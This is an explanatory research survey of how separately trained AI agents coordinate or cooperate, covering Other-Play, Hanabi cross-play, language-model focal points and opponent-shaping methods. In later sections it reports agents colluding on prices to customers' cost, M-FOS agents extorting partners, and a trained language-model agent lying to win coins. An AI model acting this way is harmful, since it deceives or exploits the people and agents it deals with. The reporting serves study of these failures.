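A better training algorithm would not help. Any method that maximises the team's return in its own simulator will reject the odd lever, because its reward is 0.9 rather than 1. This applies to both independent learners and CTDE, since in both the robots adapt to their training partners.

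Hu and colleagues propose a different objective, called Other-Play:

maximise E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

J is the team's return, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In this game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. Two robots that have settled on lever 4 now match only if the shuffle leaves lever 4 in place, so they score 1/9 on average. The shuffle never moves the odd lever, so choosing it still scores 0.9. Each company can work this out without any data from the other.

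The companies do have to agree beforehand to use Other-Play, and they have to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues accept the need for this agreement. They imagine designers who cannot coordinate their agents' policies and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

The same problem is much harder to spot in the card game Hanabi. Players cannot see their own cards and hints are scarce, so it helps to give hints extra meanings, and there are many ways to do this. Hu and colleagues trained agents with SAD, then a leading method for the game. They also tried adding Other-Play and an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents for each combination, using four network designs, and scored them out of 25.

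| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, so a developer who measured only self-play would see no reason to prefer one method. In cross-play, one SAD agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

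Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training, so no single colour can carry a private meaning. Some private codes survive because they don't depend on which colour is used. One agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, playing one game with each.

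### Agreeing on a learning rule

Other-Play worked less well with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's method makes agents interpret a partner's past actions as if they came from a known reference policy, which leaves less room for private codes.

A simpler method has since done even better in Hanabi. IPPO can give agents a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping their choices partly random. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. Two-player cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores stayed at about 24.5. Four-player cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

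Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough entropy bonus, an idealised policy gradient reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, though that policy may not be a good one. In the lever game, an ordinary lever earns 0.1 on average against a partner that pulls at random, and the odd lever earns 0.09. A strong entropy bonus would therefore favour the nine ordinary levers and leave the agents with no way to choose among them. The method also failed in Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, where agents became compatible only once the bonus was so large that they could hardly learn.

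All these cross-play tests used one research team's code, whereas separate developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in network design, learning-rate schedule and other details, and discarded the 11 that played Yokai poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The similar scores are encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and tested them on a single game.

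The results also depend on both developers using the same rule. This setting is usually called *zero-shot coordination*. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes it from *ad hoc teamplay*, where an agent's partners can be of any origin. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested IPPO agents with a high entropy bonus in both settings. The agents scored 24.43 with partners from other runs of the same method, 11.64 with bots that had learned from human games, and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the written conventions of human players.

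### Language models and shared conventions

Hu and colleagues assumed that the levers have no labels. Real levers have positions, and two strangers might both pull the leftmost one because it stands out, a choice game theorists call a focal point. Pulling the leftmost lever for a reward of 1 is better than pulling the odd one for 0.9 if the players match more than 90% of the time. Language models from different companies learn from similar human text, so they might share enough focal points to coordinate without a joint training run.

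In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from experiments in which people succeed by choosing the same answer as a stranger. The models often matched or beat humans, but did clearly worse on one of the two question sets, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. Asking for the most culturally relevant answer raised a mixed group to human level or above, but more reasoning did not help.

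Even copies of one model do not always coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that were told they were playing with each other but could not communicate. Pairs often did better than the game-theoretic baseline, especially when they had to match actions. Larger teams were far less reliable, and most fell below the baseline when each agent had three actions.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found coordination failures between agents from different companies in a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can decline to guess for 0.5. If Bob interprets the light correctly with probability p and always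 guesses, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. This beats the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 75%.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used "light on" to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model called its own convention the usual or natural one. Programs that models wrote to play the game failed in a similar way. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired "cat" with "on". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, and so paired "cat" with "off".

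Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short text of general advice, mainly to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. This is the language-model version of agreeing on a learning rule. The models now consistently removed the wall, but the advice also made them too cautious in games where they needed to develop a convention as they played.

Chirra and colleagues, from the same laboratory, got much better results with newer models. Hayler and colleagues had models write each program in one attempt, but Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. They also told each model to make its program work with independently written partners. The finished programs played without the models' help. The table compares them with Off-Belief Learning in two-player Hanabi.

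| Agent | Partner from another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| IPPO, guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Human players publish the written conventions in the third row, and Will-Hanabi follows them. Using these conventions raised the score with that bot by more than 5 points without any joint training. In the last row, a neural network learned by self-play but received a penalty for departing from the choices of a program that followed the written conventions. The network worked well with all three kinds of partner.

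The programs also achieved the best cross-play scores so far in Yokai and on all six kitchen layouts tested in OvercookedV2. In one layout, where cooks have to settle on a convention as they work, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with strangers, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own partners and 218 with strangers. Pairs of programs written by different companies' models also beat earlier methods' best cross-play scores in every Yokai and kitchen setting tested.

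When Chirra and colleagues asked only for high self-play scores, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, so greater capability alone does not close the gap. It is unclear how much the models relied on what they already knew. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods, and the models also did well on two new layouts. But common training data may still have given the models similar ideas about what a sensible partner would do.

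Later training can remove this common ground. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5. One received further training on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified models. The model is old and the researchers chose opposite rules on purpose, but developers could introduce conflicting rules by accident when adapting a common model for different customers.

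Many of these problems would disappear if the agents could talk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. For this to work, the agents need time to talk and must understand the words in the same way. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) paired language models, gave each model half of a maze map, and let the two discuss the route. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row.

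### Would rival developers train together?

The companies could also try to restore some of the joint training by exchanging copies of their agents, giving each other access through a public interface, or fine-tuning both agents together in a common simulator.

Sharing an interface reveals much less than sharing a copy. In the lever game, the second company only needs to see that the first company's robot pulls lever 4, and can then train its own robot to do the same. This is ordinary single-agent learning with a fixed partner. For more complex games, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of a partner's observed behaviour steered self-play towards that partner's conventions. But one company has to fix its robot's behaviour before the other adapts. If the robots start on levers 4 and 7 and both companies adapt at the same time, the robots swap levers and still fail to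 match.

People disagree about whether rival AI laboratories would train their systems together to prepare them for one another. Sceptics expect laboratories to guard their most powerful systems closely and to distrust a competitor's proposal for joint training. Some laboratories might not care about the problem. On this view, joint training is unlikely without a special effort to bring it about, and systems will instead learn about each other after deployment.

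The case for joint training is strongest for rare, high-stakes encounters. A system that learns on the job may not meet such a situation until it matters, but developers could fine-tune their systems together in simulations of it, even after release. Some of the most profitable uses, such as financial trading, are hard to simulate, so agents there may learn mainly from real data, with other companies' systems as part of the environment. However, data on a newly released system is scarce, and it goes out of date quickly if the system keeps improving. Developers may also be reluctant to train jointly because they don't want their systems to be predictable to rivals.

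The sceptics are probably right about exchanging the models themselves, but secrecy is a weaker argument against testing through public interfaces. Chirra and colleagues estimate that most of their experiments, including those that paired OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, can be repeated with two subscriptions at about $200 a month each. Developers with a shared goal also have little reason to hide their conventions. The Hanabi results suggest that a written description of those conventions can help agents coordinate a great deal.

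Davidson and colleagues are less optimistic about written standards. They argue that no protocol can cover every situation in advance, and that nobody can force agents controlled by different parties to follow one. Enforcement matters less when the agents share a reward, because a developer that ignores the standard also lowers its own return. But the standard will still have gaps, and an updated version of one company's agent may no longer follow the conventions that its partners learned.

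## What self-interested agents learn when trained separately

If the rival clients with robots in the loading yard bought them from different companies, each company would train its robot separately and reward it only for serving its own client. In a single encounter both robots defect, but these robots would meet every day, and repeated encounters can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that maximise only their own reward.

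### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play the same dilemma over and over and can base each move on what happened before. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested learning agents on it with these payoffs, agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
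| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the partner does, an agent gets 1 more in the current round by defecting. It also gets 2 more whenever its partner cooperates.

Suppose agent 2 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying agent 1's previous move. Each time agent 1 defects, it gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when agent 2 defects in return. With a discount factor γ, each defection therefore changes agent 1's return by 1 − 2γ. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so each defection lowers agent 1's return by 0.92. Its best reply is to cooperate forever, for a return of −1 / (1 − 0.96) = −25, whereas defecting forever would give −48. Two agents playing tit-for-tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium as long as γ is at least 1/2.

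Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, since an agent that cooperated alone would get −3 instead of −2. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, but it doesn't predict which one a pair of learning agents will reach.

### Why simple learners defect

Foerster and colleagues call a learner naive if it adjusts its policy to raise its own return while treating its partner's policy as fixed. Each policy in their experiment consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which is enough to express tit-for-tat. The game is small enough to calculate returns and gradients exactly, so noise and poor exploration could not impair learning.

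Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, close to the −2 that permanent defection gives. Pairs that estimated their gradients from sampled play also averaged −1.98. Agents trained with the paper's own method, which accounts for how the partner will learn, averaged −1.06 with exact gradients, so the policies were capable of cooperation.

A partner slightly more general than tit-for-tat helps explain the failure. It cooperates with probability p after agent 1 has cooperated and q after agent 1 has defected. Cooperating lowers agent 1's reward by one point now and raises its expected discounted reward from the next round by 2γ(p − q), so agent 1 gains only if p − q is more than 1/(2γ), or about 0.52. Tit-for-tat exceeds this threshold, with a difference of 1, but policies are random at the start of training, so few agents will. When neither agent does,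 both learn to defect more often. Rewarding a partner's cooperation also lowers an agent's reward by a point, which it recovers only if its partner already reciprocates, so neither has a reason to start reciprocating.

These agents already had the exact gradients that a centralised critic like MADDPG's could at best estimate. The lack of joint training therefore does not explain this result, at least if joint training means using such a critic.

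Being able to predict the partner's move is not enough to produce cooperation either. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), naive learners with this ability still learned mutual defection. They cooperated at high levels at first if both started close to a policy of cooperating with cooperators.

### Dilemmas that play out over time

In a sequential social dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects through a long series of movements rather than the single choice of a matrix game. One example is the Coin Game, which Foerster and colleagues also used. A red and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes one of the other agent's colour, the other loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, half of each agent's coins are the wrong colour, so each coin takes an average of 1 point from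 the other agent and both end up with about 0. Naive learners did this, picking up coins regardless of colour.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) shows that the outcome also depends on the environment. In its Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward. A wolf can hunt alone, but a joint capture earns a larger reward. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the radius and the bonus for a joint capture were large.

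The experimenters then treated the policies learned under these generous conditions as "cooperate" and those learned under the opposite conditions as "defect". They played the policies against each other and put the average rewards in a payoff table. Depending on the settings, this table could be a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt. In chicken, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector. In a stag hunt, it does best by doing whatever its partner does, so two selfish agents that are already cooperating have no reason to stop. Separately trained agents with their own rewards can thus learn to cooperate if their environment rewards cooperation.

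Overuse of a common resource, such as the apples in Harvest, is harder to avoid. In one version of that game, agents can also "tag" one another, which temporarily removes the tagged agent from the map but gives the tagger no direct reward. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases that earlier studies observed. The agents first explore and harvest inefficiently. Once they become good at harvesting, they deplete the apples and fight. Later they adopt more sustainable strategies.

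Selfish learners can sometimes recover from a tragedy of the commons, though perhaps not fully. In Guo and colleagues' tests, they still collected far less than agents with a common reward. Total reward doesn't capture everything that goes wrong, so Caftory and colleagues also measure sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that collects all the apples within the first 100 steps scores about 50, while a group that harvests steadily scores about 500.

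Caftory and colleagues change the reward to get a different outcome. Their program compares whole episodes by a chosen measure, such as sustainability or equality, and trains one network to predict rewards that fit these comparisons. Each agent then learns from its own observations and the predicted rewards. They report that this brought behaviour closer to the chosen goals than standard rewards did. The method does not need a centralised critic, but rival principals would still have to agree on the goal first.

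### Independent learning and CTDE in Coopetition-Gym

None of these experiments compares independent learning with CTDE. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) compares seven independent algorithms with nine CTDE algorithms in 20 simulated environments. "Coopetition" is a term from management research for relationships in which firms create value together and compete over how to divide it. Each environment has two to six agents, and at every step each agent chooses a single number, its level of cooperation. Pant and Yu based four of the environments on real cases, including Apple's App Store and Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels.

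The environment calculates a payoff πᵢ for each agent, which the experimenters can turn into a reward in three ways:

- **Private:** agent i's reward is πᵢ.
- **Partly shared:** the reward is πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ, where the weight Dᵢⱼ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much agent i depends on agent j. Many environments add a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity.
- **Fully shared:** every agent's reward is the average of all the payoffs.

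In the LCD venture, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, and Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64. A robot in the loading yard would do better by cooperating with a cooperative partner if 3 + 3D were more than 5, which requires a weight D above 2/3. Sony's weight would be enough, and Samsung's would fall just short.

The clearest result comes from the App Store environment, which has three agents: Apple, a leading developer and a marginal developer. The table compares the best independent method with the best CTDE method. A positive number means that independent learning did better.

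| Reward | Difference in return |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Partly shared | −1.7% |
| Fully shared | −3.5% |

The passage introducing this result gives the opposite direction, but the paper's detailed discussion and chart caption both match the figures above. The leading approach changed between private and partly shared reward in 11 of the 20 environments, in nine of them in the same direction as here.

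This pattern makes sense if joint training is most useful when agents have a common goal. But Pant and Yu do not explain how they ran QMIX, VDN and COMA on private rewards, given that all three train towards a single team return. VDN, as Sunehag and colleagues designed it, also needs discrete actions, whereas cooperation levels in these environments are continuous. If the program averaged the private payoffs to get a training target, these methods were using the fully shared reward, and the comparison is between agents with different goals. If it gave each agent its own target, the methods were no longer the standard ones. The 8.1% lead is hard to interpret without knowing which of these happened.

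The differences are also small. Pant and Yu group the environments by their main mechanism and give confidence intervals for the partly shared reward. ISAC was the best independent method in every group. In ISAC, each agent separately runs soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied.

| Main mechanism | Best CTDE method | ISAC's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
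| Fixed interdependence | QMIX | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The App Store environment is in the reciprocity group, where the interval includes zero, so a CTDE lead of 1.7% there could easily be chance. Another passage in the paper contradicts the table by stating that CTDE has the advantage in collective action and that independent learning does at least as well in reciprocity.

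The differences between algorithms are much larger than the difference between the best method of each type. MASAC is SAC with a centralised critic, and MAPPO is the centralised counterpart of IPPO. In the reciprocity group, ISAC averaged 122,285 and MASAC 85,620, while IPPO averaged 31,450 and MAPPO 62,120. Choosing cooperation levels at random gave 42,680. SAC did worse with centralised training in all four groups, while PPO did better with it in all three groups for which the paper lists both versions. As in StarCraft, the choice of algorithm mattered more than whether training was centralised, although here PPO did badly. ISAC and IPPO also ran on different training software from the CTDE methods, which may account for part of the gap between the independent and centralised versions of each algorithm.

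Central training may have little advantage in the Coopetition-Gym environments. According to the online documentation, the observations include every agent's cooperation level and the trust between each pair. A critic that sees all the agents' observations therefore gets little information that a local critic lacks. The documentation also reports interim results from ten of the environments, in which a policy that always cooperated at 50% beat every learning algorithm.

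Pant and Yu make another claim that bears on selfish agents. They report that several algorithms cooperated more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, even with private rewards. For the collective-action environments, the prediction itself looks wrong. In the basic model, a team produces 25 × (total effort)^0.7 and divides it equally, and each agent pays 1 per unit of its own effort. The paper puts the equilibrium for four agents at 3.53 units each, out of a possible 50. But an agent gains from extra effort as long as

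(25 × 0.7 / 4) × (total effort)^(−0.3) > 1

which is true until total effort reaches about 137, or 34 units each. Agents could therefore contribute far more than 3.53 units and still be acting selfishly.

All of these results come from one research group, which also designed the environments. The results suggest that how rewards are shared can change which training approach does better, but they are weak evidence that independent learning is better for selfish agents.

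### When cooperation harms outsiders

In the examples so far, cooperation was good for everyone involved. Now suppose two agents set prices for competing shops. An agent cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. The shops face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the loading yard, but customers pay higher prices when both agents cooperate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that independent Q-learners can learn to keep prices high. Each simulated firm had its own algorithm, which observed the previous round's prices and learned only from its own profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With two firms, they typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other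 cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. As with tit-for-tat, this response makes undercutting less attractive.

Critics question how far the result applies to real markets. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which is a long time for a shop that changes its prices once a day. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depend heavily on how the algorithms learn, and were much lower when each algorithm also worked out what it would have earned at other prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied simulated traders of stored electricity and argued that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration, because some algorithms keep prices high without discovering that undercutting would be profitable. This explanation would also fit the finding that naive learners with exact information about their own returns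 defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more. The objection about training time does not apply to these agents because they did not have to learn from scratch by trial and error.

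Separate training therefore does not guarantee competition, but joint training on a shared reward would be worse for customers. If one developer supplied both shops and trained their agents with QMIX on the sum of the two profits, it would be training them to act as a cartel.

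## Ways to reach cooperation without a joint trainer

Developers who want their agents to cooperate but will not train them together can change how each agent learns, or change what it gains by cooperating. Most of these methods still require the developers to share something, such as rewards, practice partners or a contract. Whether rivals could use a method depends largely on what they would have to share.

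### LOLA

Naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In opponent shaping, an agent instead accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's return when the two agents' policies have weights θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ as things stand. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. For small steps, this gives the update

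θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here α and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to the weights of agents 1 and 2, respectively. The term α∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return depends on agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns.

Suppose agent 1, like the partner in the previous section, cooperates with probability p after agent 2 cooperates and q after agent 2 defects. Agent 2 then gains 2γ(p − q) − 1 by cooperating. If γ is 0.96 and agent 1 raises p by 0.1, that gain rises by 0.19. Agent 2 learns to cooperate more, and agent 1 gains 2 points each time it does. The last term therefore raises p and lowers q, moving agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

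This works only if the agents meet again. In a single encounter in the loading yard, a robot that cooperates more makes defecting more rewarding for its partner, so the last term pushes the first robot further towards defection.

LOLA agents earned the near-cooperative average reward of −1.06 reported in the previous section. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. A selfish developer would also have reason to adopt LOLA, because in a separate test, switching from naive learning raised an agent's own average from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive partner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA partner.

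However, the update requires the other agent's exact parameters, θ₂, and V₂, which depends on that agent's rewards, so a rival would have to share both. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates θ₂ from the other agent's observed behaviour, though its update still uses that agent's rewards. In the Coin Game, about 60% of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80% for agents that knew the true parameters and 50% for agents that take any coin.

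LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use it. This can lead to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) that two LOLA agents averaged about −86. Each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

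### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, learns by trial and error how to influence a partner over many of its updates. Training works as follows:

1. Both agents start with new policies.
2. They play an episode. The partner then updates its policy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode.
3. After a fixed number of episodes, 100 in the matrix games and 16 in the Coin Game, the program adds up the M-FOS agent's rewards. It adjusts how M-FOS chooses policies so as to increase this total.
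4. The program resets the partner and starts again.

M-FOS doesn't need to know the partner's rewards or learning rule. In the matrix games it still observed the partner's policy after every update, but in the Coin Game it observed only how the partner had played.

The restarts are a serious obstacle between rivals, because no company would let a competitor repeatedly return its product to an untrained state. A developer could train its agent against simulated learners instead, but the results would carry over only if real partners learned in a similar way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* adds that the method needs many training episodes, which is a problem in settings such as driving, where mistakes can be fatal.

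M-FOS also often exploits its partner. The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Partner | M-FOS | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until its partner cooperates, then alternates between taking advantage of it and defecting. The partner adapts too slowly, so it scores below the −2 it would get from permanent mutual defection. The result against LOLA depends on which of two optimisers Lu and colleagues used to train M-FOS. The table shows the result with the optimiser that gave M-FOS the higher score. With the other, both agents got about −1.

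M-FOS exploited even a faster partner in a test by Lu and colleagues. The partner saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated a near-perfect reply, but M-FOS still averaged a reward of −0.71. It had learned extortion, a strategy that punishes defection but rewards cooperation only most of the time. The partner's best reply is to keep cooperating, although M-FOS takes most of the benefit.

Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, but one laboratory controlled their training schedule. They trained mostly against naive learners at first and increasingly against each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that preventing M-FOS from extorting weaker partners required rewarding it for the average return of all players. Rival principals lack such a shared reward. The foundation also suggests that agents could report extortion to a trusted enforcement agency.

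Language models can also shape one another's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the model-free approach to language models and reports exploitation in some games and mutually beneficial outcomes in others.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second derivatives become impractical to compute for large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced them with a product of advantages. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions that it values highly. Agent 1 then uses an ordinary policy gradient, but with its advantage A₁ at step t replaced by

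A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ S(t) A₂(t)

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at step t, and β sets the strength of the extra term. S(t) is the sum of agent 1's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more. Agent 1 becomes more likely to do things that benefit its partner if the interaction has gone well for agent 1, and less likely if it has gone badly.

For example, suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, and that βγ = 1. After a good history with S = 1, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so agent 1 learns to cooperate more. After a bad history with S = −1, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

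They also tested Advantage Alignment in a version of the Harvest game, where five copies of the trained agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, it scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

The rule does not use the partner's parameters, but calculating A₂ requires the partner's rewards. When Duque and colleagues tested their method on bargaining over items, they made each agent's valuations public so that it would not have an unfair advantage over PPO. Rival developers have good reasons to keep such information private.

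In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to language models. They describe their training as "centralized with respect to reward information", although the trained agents act only on their own observations. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, depending on privately dealt rock, paper or scissors hands. The players exchange messages, then each propose how many coins to take. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins and average (5 × 10 + 5 × 1) / 2 = 27.5.

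| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards against own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of rewards gave the best result when both agents did it, but an agent trained this way had no defence against a selfish one. Advantage Alignment produced a smaller joint gain but protected agents against selfish ones.

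Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish agents against partners that no longer learned. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins it should have kept. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more reward. This result is unusually relevant to separate developers because the two agents did not learn together. But the method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents, and all three runs with a different language model broke down.

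### Inferring the partner during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish agents to cooperate without giving them access to one another's parameters, rewards or learning rules. Their agents use sequence models, which take the whole history of a game as input. Such a model can adapt to its partner within a game while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

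The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each agent 1, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner got −1. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each consisting of five random probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiment. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

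Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was a standard independent actor-critic method called A2C. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a model to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses this model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and chooses actions with probability

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(β Q(h, a))

where h is the history, p is the model's prediction of the agent's own action, and Q is the average return in the simulations. PPI began with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies. It then went through 30 rounds of playing and retraining, with 20,000 new games in each.

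Under both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism from earlier work on learning-aware agents, and they tested it one step at a time:

- **Varied partners teach adaptation.** An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to a good reply within a single game.
- **Adaptation makes an agent exploitable.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because it could steer its partner into cooperating on unequal terms. It earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
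- **Mutual extortion produces cooperation.** They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each made defection costly for the other, and each adapted to this pressure by cooperating more. Weight updates reinforced the change, and with PPI the pair moved to cooperation.

In the mixed pool, an agent has to keep adapting to do well against the fixed strategies, so other learners can influence it. At the same time, it learns to influence them.

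Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, agents received a description of each fixed strategy at the start, or a signal that their partner was a learner, and they ended in mutual defection. They no longer had to infer anything from their partner's behaviour, so they had little reason to adapt to it. In the second, the fixed strategies were left out of the pool, and the agents also defected. For PPI, the second test also changed the initial training data, so it isolates the effect of the pool less cleanly.

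Ten runs per method is reasonable for such a small game. The A2C results were less stable. Pairs of A2C extorters that trained together first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

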